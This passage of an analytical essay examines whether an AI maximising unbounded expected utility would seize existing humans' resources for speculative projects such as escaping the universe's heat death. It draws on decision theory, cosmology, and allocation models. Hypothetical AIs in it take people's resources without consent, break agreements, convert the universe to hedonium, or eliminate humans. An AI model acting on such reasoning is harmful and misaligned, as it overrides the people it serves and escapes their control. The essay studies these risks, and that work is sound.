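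In a simplified version of this model, the probability that the total value exceeds some large number v falls roughly in proportion to 1/√v, so quadrupling v only halves the probability. Each fourfold increase in value therefore roughly doubles the contribution to the expected value, as in the series 2 + 4 + 8 + …, and the good futures contribute an infinite amount in total. The average life might also be bad, and the bad futures contribute an infinite negative amount. We can't subtract one infinity from the other, so the expected value is undefined even though every possible future has a finite value.

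Wilkinson claims only that we shouldn't give this model a probability of zero. Suppose an AI gives it a one in a billion chance of being right. Multiplying both infinities by a billionth doesn't make them finite, so the expected value of every action the AI could take is still undefined. For the same reason, the problem remains even if endless growth may be physically impossible or some disaster might reach every cluster at once, as long as the AI isn't certain of either. Both infinities also remain if good lives are likelier than bad ones.

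Wilkinson gives the example of choosing between Sugar Puffs and Frosties for breakfast, when neither is more likely to affect the future in any particular way. Expected value theory can't rank them, even as equally good. It also can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing. An AI that followed only this theory would have no reason either to take people's resources for a speculative project or to leave them alone.

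### What the AI would do instead

A real AI would still act, but it can add up only finitely many terms, and its choice can depend on how many it adds. Consider again the hypotheses with probability 2^−n and payoff 4^n. Suppose the AI can either support ten billion people for certain or use their resources on a project that would raise its chance of collecting the payoff by one in a million. The table shows what the project seems to be worth if the AI considers only the first few hypotheses.

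| Hypotheses considered | Expected good lives from the project | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | Supports the people |
| 40 | 2.2 million | Supports the people |
| 52 | 9 billion | Supports the people |
| 53 | 18 billion | Takes their resources |
| 60 | 2.3 trillion | Takes their resources |

The AI's values and beliefs are the same in every row. Someone who tested it when it could consider 50 hypotheses would find it harmless, but a slightly faster computer would make it dangerous. If the even-numbered hypotheses predicted 4^n bad lives instead of good ones, the AI would change its mind about the project with every extra hypothesis. It would value the project at about −770 billion after 60 hypotheses and at +1.5 trillion after 61.

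Arbitrary choices can matter even when expected utility is finite. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected discounted reward. AIXI starts from a "universal" prior, which gives each environment some probability, but many priors qualify. Under one such prior, all actions are equally good for AIXI if its lifetime is finite. Another prior makes AIXI follow whatever computable policy the prior's designer picked, as long as its expected future rewards don't fall too close to zero.

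Philosophers have tried to replace these arbitrary stopping points with a principle. Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two options at matching points of their distributions, such as median against median. It ranks saving a child above doing nothing, because saving the child raises every point by one life. But it cannot rank two options when one changes the probability that civilisation survives into the distant future, as a project to outlast the stars presumably would.

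Wilkinson defends a stronger method. It orders an option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a small, equal amount of probability from each end, and calculates the expected value of the rest. The option's value is the number this approaches as the amount removed shrinks toward zero. A future that is as likely to be bad by any given amount as it is to be good by that amount gets a value of zero.

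The result depends on cutting equally at both ends. In Wilkinson's simplified model, the expected value is zero for every n if we ignore totals below −n and above n, but it grows without limit as n increases if we ignore totals below −n and above 2n. Wilkinson replies that his order is the only one that treats all symmetrical gambles as we intuitively should. Another drawback is that mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their ranking, which ordinary expected value theory never allows.

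Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, attributes the problem to using mathematics with only one positive infinity, which makes all infinitely valuable options tie. He instead uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite numbers of many sizes. In his system, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it. Ord thinks it is premature to give up unbounded utility because of a technical problem that has a technical solution. However, some sums still have no definite answer. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice in how we construct the numbers.

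Neither repair would reassure Kruel. The unrepaired theory doesn't rank the speculative project at all, but the repaired ones favor it even when its chance of success is tiny. On Ord's approach, a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite, so it outweighs ten billion lives. Wilkinson points out that his own method has a similar result. If the distant future is more likely to be good than bad in the way his model describes, even a slight increase in the probability of reaching it is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. He suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory will have this result.

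Wilkinson also considers making the AI sensitive to risk, so that vast gains and losses count for less. For instance, taking the fourth root of each total would give his simplified model a finite expected utility. This wouldn't help in de Blanc's environments, because the fourth root of an unbounded utility function is still unbounded.

### Always better to wait

An agent can also lack a best policy even when every policy has a finite value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can either wait or act at each step. It gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first acts. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. The agent doesn't discount later rewards.

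Whatever step the agent plans to act on, acting one step later would be better. But if it waits forever, it gets nothing, which is the worst possible result. So there is no best policy, even though utility never exceeds 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy does exist if utility is continuous, which roughly means that what happens after a long enough time can make only a small difference. Utility isn't continuous here, because an agent that has waited a million steps can still end up with nearly 1 or with 0.

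Kruel's question of when anyone gets to enjoy life is about this kind of delay. In the LessWrong discussion *Q: What has Rationality Done for You?*, he wrote that someone who enjoys climbing mountains should put it off until after a successful transition to advanced AI, when it will be safer. He added that the resources will then be more useful for fighting hostile aliens, and after that for fixing the heat death of the universe, so "you never hit diminishing returns."

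Several people replied that he needed to rest, because a person who burns out achieves less over a lifetime. This is good advice for a human, but it wouldn't give an AI that never tires a reason to stop. Another compared fun to a cheap chocolate bar, which costs too little to affect whether a poor family can pay its bills. That comparison works if the AI knows the bar makes no difference. If it isn't sure, each bar has a small chance of making a difference, and an AI would take that chance into account if the possible gain were large enough.

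Risk is a better reason to stop waiting. If Wyeth and Hutter's agent had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed at each step, it would do best to act at step 10 or 11, because waiting longer would add too little to the reward to justify the risk.

An agent with unbounded utility may not stop even then. Suppose an AI's resources grow by 2 per cent a year until it spends them on good lives, and each year it has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. For an agent with u = w, waiting a year multiplies expected utility by 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098, so waiting always looks better. After 1,000 years it could support about 400 million times as many lives, but it has only about one chance in 23,000 of keeping its resources that long. An agent with u = ln(1 + w) that starts with one unit would spend everything after about 66 years. Kruel was therefore right about the linear agent, whose returns never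 diminish, but not about every agent with unbounded utility.

Even the linear agent has no reason to wait forever, because that plan is certain to produce no good lives. But for every date it could choose, some later date is better. Wyeth and Hutter's agent could settle for a nearly optimal policy, such as acting at step 1,000 for a reward of 0.999. The linear agent can't do the same, because its expected utility has no upper limit to approach. Its designers would have to give it a date, or some other rule for when to stop saving, and they couldn't derive that choice from its utility function.

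## What the speculative payoffs could be and whether more resources would help

Premise 3 is that some speculative project has a payoff large enough to outweigh its improbability. This is partly a claim about physics, because even the linear agent can't get more good lives than the universe has room for.

### What known physics allows

The best-known estimate comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star, using technology that engineers have at least outlined, could perform about 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer, so one star could run 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster could run 10^38. If a life lasts a century, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^29 potential lives. For readers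 who doubt that simulated minds count, Bostrom also estimates ten billion biological people per star, or 10^23 in all.

The supercluster is a small part of what a civilisation could reach. Gott, Jurić and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimate that radio signals from Earth will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, even light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, and that distance is shrinking. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put it at 14.5 billion light-years, while the observable universe extends to about 46.5 billion.

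If a civilisation settled all 2 × 10^21 stars and ran 10^25 minds at each of them for ten billion years, it would support about 2 × 10^54 lives of a century each. This estimate ignores the billions of years it would take to reach the stars, and that some stars last much longer than others. Eventually the stars go out, matter probably decays and black holes evaporate, leaving lone particles too far apart to affect one another. Kruel asked whether we should pay to escape this heat death.

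### The case that value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim argue that no decision can have infinite value unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. Only a finite amount of matter and energy is within reach, and only for a finite time. A finite region with finite energy can store only so much information, because storing more takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. One standard bound puts the limit for the reachable universe at 8.3 × 10^121 bits. The reachable universe can therefore be in only finitely many distinguishable states, and an agent that ranks them must rank one of them highest.

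The limits apply to ordinary economic growth too. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by 10^860, but the Milky Way has only enough mass for 4 × 10^40 human bodies. Even if each of those people produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year for all that time, humanity would earn an annual return of only about 0.08 per cent on everything it could invest today.

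Some people think that one good can be infinitely better than another, as a human life might be compared with any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim answer that a large finite number does the same job. Suppose that no more than M of any good can exist. Give a blueberry a value of 1, a banana M + 1 and a human life (M + 1)². One life then outweighs all the bananas and blueberries that could ever exist. (Sandberg and Manheim's own formula gives the top good a value of M² + 1, which is slightly too low. With M = 10, ten bananas and ten blueberries would be worth 120, and a life only 101.)

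Sandberg and Manheim also consider an agent that cares about a payoff however improbable it is. In their example, a man turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. If he really thinks the chance is that low, no bank statement or newspaper could convince him that he had won, because fraud or delusion would always be a more likely explanation. They find it absurd to choose something you could never believe had happened, so they would ignore any probability too low for possible evidence to overcome. This doesn't help much with Kruel's question, because they allow for evidence so strong that the cut-off is around one in 10^(4 × 10^122), and a 10^−20 chance of outlasting the stars is far above that.

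Infinite value might also exist beyond the reachable region. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, argue that the universe appears to contain infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that we should at least take seriously the possibility that the universe is enormously large. But as Sandberg and Manheim point out, value that nobody can affect gives no reason to choose one action over another.

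They can't refute the objection that physics may be wrong, but they doubt that it is wrong in a way that would help. New theories usually refine old ones and have tended to add limits, as when relativity ruled out motions that classical mechanics allowed. Sandberg and Manheim still think it reasonable to give infinite payoffs a very small probability, and they admit that this makes expected value infinite. They fall back on the argument that an agent doesn't have to be risk-neutral about such payoffs. Their reason, much like Monton's, is that nobody gets to bet repeatedly on which laws of physics hold.

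If they are right about physics, an AI with u = w can get at most about 2 × 10^54 units of utility on Bostrom's assumptions. The agent with u = ln(1 + w) would then never give up ten billion lives for a 10^−20 chance of any payoff. It would need a payoff of about 10^(10^21) lives, more than the reachable universe could hold even if each life took only one bit of storage.

The linear agent is still dangerous because a finite payoff can be very large. It would give up ten billion lives for any chance above 5 × 10^−45 of filling the reachable universe. That gamble is on settling the stars, which breaks no known physical law, whereas Kruel's project can pay off only if known physics is wrong or incomplete.

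### How settled the cosmic future is

Physics is certainly incomplete. Dark energy is the name for whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion. Nobody knows what it is, and *Illuminating the Physics of Cosmic Origin and Evolution* (2026) calls this the biggest open problem in cosmology. In 2021, Sandberg and Manheim wrote that there was no evidence for or against dark energy changing over time, but there is now. Gialamas (2026) reports in *Evolving dark energy after DESI* that a large survey of galaxies, combined with other data, favours a recent fall in dark energy's density.

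Gialamas fits a model in which dark energy comes from a field rolling down a slope, and finds a 93.8 per cent probability that the bottom of the slope is below zero, which would mean the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. The figure depends on the model and its starting assumptions, and in the single best fit to the data the bottom is not below zero. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a different, 20-year survey don't quite fit the leading theory either. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) describes a collapse as a remote possibility, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports that the expansion is still speeding up.

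None of this gives an AI a way to avoid an eventual end, and a collapse of the universe would be an end too. For a civilisation to keep spreading forever, the expansion of the universe would have to stop accelerating for good, protons would have to be stable, and none of the other processes that physicists expect to break up matter could occur. We can be nearly sure that physics is incomplete and still think it very unlikely that it is incomplete in all of these ways at once.

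### The candidate projects

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a civilisation to survive the heat death. It would hibernate for longer and longer periods as the universe cooled, because thinking takes less energy in the cold. If each waking period used half as much energy as the one before, the total would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which is only twice the energy used in the first period, so the civilisation could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy.

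Accelerating expansion makes the plan fail because it fills space with faint radiation that never cools below a certain temperature. Correcting an error then always takes at least a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply eventually runs out. Krauss and Starkman (2000) go further and conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal material life is implausible in any universe.

Another candidate is computation beyond the known limits. Faster-than-light travel would let a civilisation leave the reachable region, and might also let it send messages into the past. A computer that could send such messages could look up the results of every available action before choosing one. Sandberg and Manheim don't rule this out, but they note that it would create problems for the idea of causation, including for any claim that an action had brought about some value. Storing unlimited information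 in a finite space would also exceed those limits, but it would make perpetual motion possible, which is a good reason to think it can't be done.

An AI might instead make new universes. Krauss and Starkman mention "baby universes" as a remaining hope, since conscious life might eventually appear in them. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* discusses a Friendly AI that creates infinitely many universes in a laboratory. It raises the possibility that these universes would be bad on average, or that identical copies of a creature in parallel universes should count only once, in which case even infinitely many universes might add only finite value.

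The remaining ideas are to leave a simulation, if we live in one, and to influence larger universes from inside our own. Wei Dai, whose comment inspired Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, discusses both in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018).

None of these writers gives a numerical probability for any of the projects. Sandberg and Manheim say only that the prior probability of the physics required for endless settlement "does not appear high". The 10^−20 in the examples is therefore a placeholder, and the real probability could be a million times higher or zero.

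### Wei Dai's larger universes

Dai suggests that someone who wants as many good lives as possible may be disappointed that our universe isn't bigger, and should look for value outside it. His example is the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists as a universe. Dai thinks that if Tegmark is right, universes with far more computing power than ours probably contain many simulations of ours, and we could probably leave some of them. We might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. Or they might let us out because they are kind or want someone to talk to.

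We might not even have to leave to influence what happens in a larger universe. A superintelligent being there could work out what we will decide and act on it.

Suppose an AI sees one chance in a trillion of influencing a universe that could support a trillion trillion times as many good lives as ours. To the linear agent, that chance is worth a trillion times as much as everything in the reachable universe. Sandberg and Manheim's limit doesn't rule out such a payoff, because it applies only to universes with physics like ours.

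The argument's weak point is its one-in-a-trillion probability. Sandberg and Manheim object that most such schemes rely on a decision theory in which your choices can matter in places you can't causally affect. They also cite the objection that Tegmark's other universes are unreachable and unfalsifiable. If no observation can count for or against these universes, the probability the AI assigns to them comes entirely from its prior.

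Dai says he isn't sure whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging. For now, he proposes only that we get into a position to work out the right answer, not that anyone commit resources to the search. He imagines a future superintelligence that first decides whether the search is a good idea, and then devotes "some fraction of the resources of this universe" to it.

By contrast, an earlier suggestion of Dai's would give a Friendly AI that accepted it less reason to sacrifice existing humans for the sake of sheer numbers. A person might partly want as many good lives as possible and partly care about other things, such as the people around them. Before the person learns how big the universe is, these two parts could agree that the first gets most of the resources if the universe is vast and the second gets most of them if it is small. Perhaps the person should act as if the parts had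 made this deal, which would give the second part most of the resources, since our universe looks small by this standard. Dai admits that a utilitarian may not accept the argument, and an AI that had only ever cared about the total would have no second part to make a deal with.

### Whether more resources would help

Premise 4 is that more resources always raise the project's expected payoff. This would be plausible if the AI already knew how to build an exit from the universe and lacked only materials, but it would first have to find out whether there is an exit.

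Dai thinks the main difficulty is philosophical. Experiments can't settle most of the questions, and one mistake could waste more value than our whole universe contains. For example, an AI might miscalculate the value of influencing another universe, or not know how to value the strange beings it found there. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simpler example of a goal that stops making sense as understanding improves. An AI tries to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven, and then learns that there are no souls. More computing power wouldn't settle what the AI should want instead.

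The AI also has plenty of time. Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, so a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk that nobody ever settles them is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The AI can therefore learn more physics before it commits to a plan. *Forecast for the Next Eon* makes the related point that the best priorities for maximising the number of future observers depend on the cosmological theory accepted at the time. If an AI had committed everything in 2021 to a plan that relied on dark energy staying constant, the newer data might have given it reason to regret that. Stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach while the AI waits, but that is mainly a reason to collect distant matter early.

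More resources could even make things worse. Sandberg and Manheim mention the possibility of deliberately causing a vacuum collapse, which would destroy space-time as we know it. The value of doing this depends on whether the future it prevented would have been good or bad. Creating new universes raises the same problem. Suppose an AI has a 2 × 10^−20 chance of creating 10^40 good lives and a 1.9 × 10^−20 chance of creating 10^40 equally bad ones. The project's expected payoff then depends on the difference between the two chances, which is only 10^−21. If the second chance were larger, putting more resources into the project would lower its expected payoff, and premise 4 would be false. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two chances were exactly equal, so an AI that didn't know which was larger would have a reason to use some resources to find out.

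### How much the humans' share would add

If existing humans kept the Sun and everything that orbits it, they would have one star out of 2 × 10^21. An AI that ran computers around all the others for ten billion years could make up for the missing one by running them a sixth of a millisecond longer.

Suppose the project has a 10^−20 chance of success if it gets every star, and the AI has already committed all of them except the Sun. The table shows how much the Sun would add to the chance of success and how many good lives success would have to bring to outweigh the loss of ten billion people. In the second row, the chance starts at zero with a single star.

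| How the chance of success grows | Extra chance from the Sun | Lives needed to outweigh ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 5 × 10^−42 | 2 × 10^51 |
| By the same amount with each tenfold increase | 1 × 10^−43 | 1 × 10^53 |
| Each further 1 per cent of the stars closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap | 2 × 10^−83 | 5 × 10^92 |
| Not at all beyond some fixed amount | 0 | No number is enough |

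Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth for a search for new physics. The other stars could support 2 × 10^54 lives without any new physics, so the linear agent would commit them all to the project only if success would bring more than 2 × 10^74 lives. A payoff of that size would easily justify taking the Sun in the first two rows, but it would be far too small in the third. Premise 4 is still true in the third row, but it gives Kruel's argument very little support unless the payoff is something like one of Dai's larger universes. A fanatical agent that gave such a payoff any real probability would take the Sun anyway.

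The humans' share won't always be so small. When the AI first gains control, it may have only one planet, and the power stations people depend on could be a large part of what it has. If people owned half the stars, as they might in the distant future Kruel had in mind, adding their half would double the project's resources.

Diminishing returns also don't guarantee that people keep the resources the project doesn't need. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an AI stops adding stars to a project once they would do more good elsewhere. One other use for a star is running simulated minds, and Bostrom estimates that a single star could support 10^25 of them. An AI that values each simulated mind as much as each of the ten billion people living around the Sun has a reason to take the Sun even if the heat death is inescapable.

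## Whether a Friendly AI would take resources from existing humans

Whether an AI would take the Sun from the people living around it depends on whether it values its own use of the Sun more than theirs (premise 5) and whether anything else in its goals or agreements protects their share (premise 6). Both premises depend on what "friendly" means, and even people who think an AI should be good for humans disagree a great deal about that.

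### How an AI might divide its resources

A small model shows what the disagreement is about. It is only an illustration. Suppose an AI has R units of resources. It gives c units to existing humans and puts the rest into the speculative project, and it chooses c to make this sum as large as possible:

U = k × ln(1 + c) + q × (R − c)

The term k × ln(1 + c) is the utility the AI gets from looking after existing humans. Each extra unit of resources spent on them adds less utility than the one before, because food and shelter help people more than luxuries do. The term q × (R − c) is the project's expected payoff, which rises by the same amount with every unit spent on the project.

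Giving the humans one more unit adds about k/(1 + c) to the total and costs the project q. The AI keeps giving until the two are equal:

k/(1 + c) = q, so c = k/q − 1

If q is at least as large as k, giving the humans even the first unit does no more good than using it in the project, so they get nothing. With k = 1,000, the division looks like this.

| q | Units for existing humans |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999,999 |
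| 1 | 999 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 |

R doesn't appear in the formula for c. As long as the AI has enough to cover the humans' share, they get 999 units at q = 1 whether it controls one planet or a thousand galaxies, and everything beyond that goes to the project.

Here k measures how much the AI cares about what existing humans get, and q is the amount one unit of resources adds to the chance of success, multiplied by the utility of success. If a unit raises the chance by 10^−20 and success has a utility of 10^20, then q is 1 and the humans get 999 units. If success has a utility of 10^23, then q is 1,000 and they get nothing.

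Doubling both k and q changes nothing, so only their ratio is in dispute. An unbounded utility function removes the upper limit on q, but doesn't by itself make q large. Nobody knows a speculative project's chance of success to within a factor of a million, so nobody can say whether q is 0.001 or 1,000. The humans would have a million units in the first case and none in the second.

The model assumes that people get less and less out of extra resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) discusses a formula of the same shape for human preferences, with a self-interested part that flattens out and a moral part that keeps rising steadily. If people are like this, once they are rich enough they will spend every further unit on their moral goals, even if they care about those goals only weakly. But some self-interested wishes don't flatten out. A person might want to live as long as possible or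 collect as many galaxies as possible. For such people, k × c would be a better description than k × ln(1 + c), and the AI would give them everything if k were larger than q and nothing if k were smaller.

The model also assumes that the project never runs into diminishing returns. If it did, and its payoff were q × ln(1 + R − c), then with k = q = 1,000 the humans would get half of everything instead of nothing. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, gives a reason to expect diminishing returns: a civilisation trying to produce infinite value would start with the most promising methods and move on to ones less and less likely to work. But he adds that if infinite value turned out to be possible, then on some ways of comparing infinities the civilisation would still want as much of it as it could get, so its returns might not diminish.

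### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the total welfare of everyone in them. An AI with this goal would give the welfare of existing humans the same weight as anyone else's, which may not be enough to save them.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose task is to find out what is morally right and do it. Suppose it discovers that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible. Running a human brain isn't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

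Haggstrom adds that if every conscious life contained more suffering than pleasure, the best achievable total would be zero and the AI would try to exterminate everyone. Most people say they are happy, but he thinks evolution might have left us deluded about that.

The same conclusion follows from many other theories of welfare. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists nine ways in which a digital mind might get more welfare than a human from the same resources. It might need fewer resources to run, think thousands of times faster, feel pleasures outside the human range, or have preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy. If such "super-beneficiaries" existed, a simple utilitarian would transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful.

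In the allocation model, this makes q large even if the AI is almost certain of success and knows roughly what each star would yield. So for a total utilitarian AI with mature technology, premise 5 is very probably true of some project, and Kruel's escape from the heat death is one of several projects that compete for the humans' share.

### Counting only existing people

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". An AI that accepted this would see no value in creating 10^40 good lives, because nobody would be worse off if those lives never began. It would have much less reason to pursue Kruel's project, which was meant to let it support many more agents.

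It wouldn't lose all of it, because existing people might want to outlive the stars. If a million more years of life are worth a million times as much as one year, each of them could gain enormously from the project. The AI might then take away a person's comfort this century for a tiny chance of giving them another trillion years. This is the Lifespan Dilemma again, except that the AI is making these trades on someone else's behalf. Since the person who would lose is also the one who might gain, it is hard to see why the AI shouldn't ask that person first.

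Taken strictly, Narveson's slogan also has implications that few people accept, such as that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* therefore says weaker versions are likely to be more popular, such as giving existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Extra weight increases k, but q still has no upper limit. If existing humans count a thousand times as much as new people, a project only has to be a thousand times better to outweigh them.

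Another version ignores good new lives but counts bad ones. An AI that held this view would accept large losses for existing humans to prevent the creation of vast numbers of miserable minds, so it might take those humans' resources for that purpose instead of for escape.

Once the super-beneficiaries are created, they are existing people too, so a rule that favours existing people no longer favours humans over them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that concerns of this kind give humans a reason not to create such beings.

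### What people would want on reflection

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the AI does what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Premise 5 is then partly a prediction about whether such people would still care about the humans who happen to be alive or would prefer to replace them with something better.

Paul Christiano and several others argued about this in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. One commenter expected that, after enough reflection, he wouldn't favor the beings alive in 2022 over possible beings that seemed "cooler". Another said he loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

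Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing agents in favour of utilitarian optimisation, however long they reflected. He thought that normal people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted, learn that they didn't want to be murdered, and so not murder them. (He allowed that some utilitarians might be an exception, at least before reflecting.)

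This seems right about most people now, but it is much weaker evidence about people who have thought for a thousand years, whom nobody has ever observed. The chicken example also shows why kindness may not be enough, because someone can wish every living chicken well and still see no reason for there to be more chickens.

Coherent extrapolated volition also blurs the difference between an AI taking people's resources and people donating them. Suppose that after long reflection everyone would donate their share to the project, as Kruel feared. An AI that took their shares today would be doing what they would have chosen. But they haven't chosen it, and agreement they would give after reflection is not much like actual agreement. If a substantial minority would still refuse after reflecting, people's wishes don't cohere, and on Yudkowsky's original proposal the AI would have no clear mandate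 to take anything.

### Rights and promises

Many ethical theories hold that some actions are wrong even when they produce the best outcome. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that theories of this kind often treat giving away everything you own as admirable but optional, and giving away what other people own as forbidden. MacAskill points out that an agent can consistently judge a fanatical gamble to be more valuable than a safe option and still accept a rule against taking it. If the AI has such a rule about people's property, premise 6 is false, and the conclusion doesn't follow however large q is. (Premise 1 is no longer quite true either, because the AI doesn't always choose the highest expected utility.)

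How the AI represents a promise to humans matters a lot. If breaking the promise reduces its utility by 10^12 units, it will break the promise for a project expected to add 10^20. The promise protects people from every project only if the AI won't consider breaking it, however large the gain.

Even if an AI could never break a rule protecting property, the rule would cover only what people already own, such as farms, houses and power stations. Nearly everything that Kruel imagined people giving up is in stars that nobody owns. An AI could therefore respect all existing property rights and still leave humans with only one planet for as long as the Sun lasts.

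Equal rights for digital minds could have worse effects. Suppose an AI divides a trillion units of income a year equally among ten billion humans, so each gets 100. If ten trillion digital minds with an equal claim then come into existence, everyone's income falls to about 0.1 units. That may be plenty for a digital mind, but the humans starve even though nobody has stolen from them.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that limits on copying digital minds needn't be unfair, because humans would probably restrict their own reproduction too if they could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

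### Setting aside a galaxy

Bostrom didn't like the all-hedonium future either, and in *Superintelligence* he proposed a compromise. The AI would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for us. A hundred billion galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure, while humans and animals would have one in which to thrive for billions of years. In fractional terms, this would achieve nearly as much good as converting everything. Bostrom was inclined to prefer this option, and thought the preference "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

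Haggstrom thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice between the two futures, because that choice affects only what happens in the Milky Way. Reserving the Milky Way might mean that 10^24 beings thrive there when 10^45 even happier ones could have lived there. If utilitarianism is true, that would be worse than every other immoral act in history put together. He suggests that pointing to the other galaxies is like excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion people are still alive. Even so, he admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for reserving the Milky Way.

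An AI with linear utility would agree with Haggstrom's arithmetic and prefer all the galaxies to all but one. The case for a preserve therefore needs another basis, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues for it from the position of people who don't yet know whose values will win. The table compares three policies, using the paper's figures for the split. The zeros are approximate.

| Who gets the resources | Value to a total utilitarian | Value by ordinary human standards |
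|---|---|---|
| Humans get everything | Close to 0 | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get everything | 100% | 0 |
| Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, humans 0.01% | About 99.99% | 90% or more |

If each side has an even chance of getting everything, each can expect about half of what it wants. The split gives both sides nearly all of what they want, so both should agree to it in advance. But once the AI is in control, it can gain the last 0.01 per cent by breaking the agreement, and a linear AI with no commitment to keep its word would do so.

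### Bounded and unbounded views of the future

Bostrom's compromise looks generous because most of us think one galaxy full of wonderful civilisations would be a superb future. But MacAskill estimates that we could affect 20 billion galaxies. He points out that, on a linear unbounded view, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve just one 20-billionth of what was possible, if nobody used the other galaxies for anything very good.

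MacAskill compares a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which people are happy, free and at peace within our solar system, with a gamble. The gamble has a 0.001 per cent chance of a nearly ideal future across the universe, and otherwise everyone goes extinct. On a linear view, the gamble is worth about as much as 200,000 ideal galaxies, so it is vastly better than one happy solar system. Most people would find choosing the gamble appalling, and MacAskill takes that as one reason to consider views on which value has an upper limit.

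Bounding an AI's utility gives existing humans only weak protection. The most natural kind of bound applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably enormous and may contain countless alien civilisations. Anything we or the AI do changes that total only slightly, and over such a small range the utility function is almost a straight line. An AI with this kind of bounded utility will therefore behave as if its utility were linear.

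In the allocation model, suppose there is already so much value elsewhere that every change on our side counts for only a millionth of what it otherwise would. Then k falls from 1,000 to 0.001 and q falls from 1 to 0.000001, but their ratio is still 1,000, so the humans still get 999 units. The limit protects them only from a project whose payoff is large compared with everything that already exists.

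A limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. If that limit were low enough, a common-sense utopia might already come close to it, and the AI would have little to gain from any project. MacAskill thinks views like this have serious problems, including that they can rank an option below one that it stochastically dominates.

Bounded values can also be demanding. Suppose the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things each have their own limit. A universe-wide civilisation would then be so close to the limit on good that more good would hardly count, while a little bad would still count heavily. In his model, using one part in 10^22 of all resources for bad ends would lose half the value of the best future. With 2 × 10^21 stars in reach, that is about a fifth of one star's resources. An AI with these values might have no use of its own for humans' resources, but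 it would have a strong motive to control how humans used them.

### How much it costs to spare people

Much of the public argument about whether a superintelligence would leave humans alone concerns AIs that care very little, or not at all, about humans. It starts from the observation that people need very few resources.

Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it won't save anyone. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky. An AI that enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would give up that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give it to you unless he wants to. An AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to give up even that little energy.

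Human bodies need 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for eight billion people, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that an AI wouldn't spare even this small amount unless it cared about the outcome.

Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, so an indifferent AI would have a reason to get rid of them even if it didn't need their resources.

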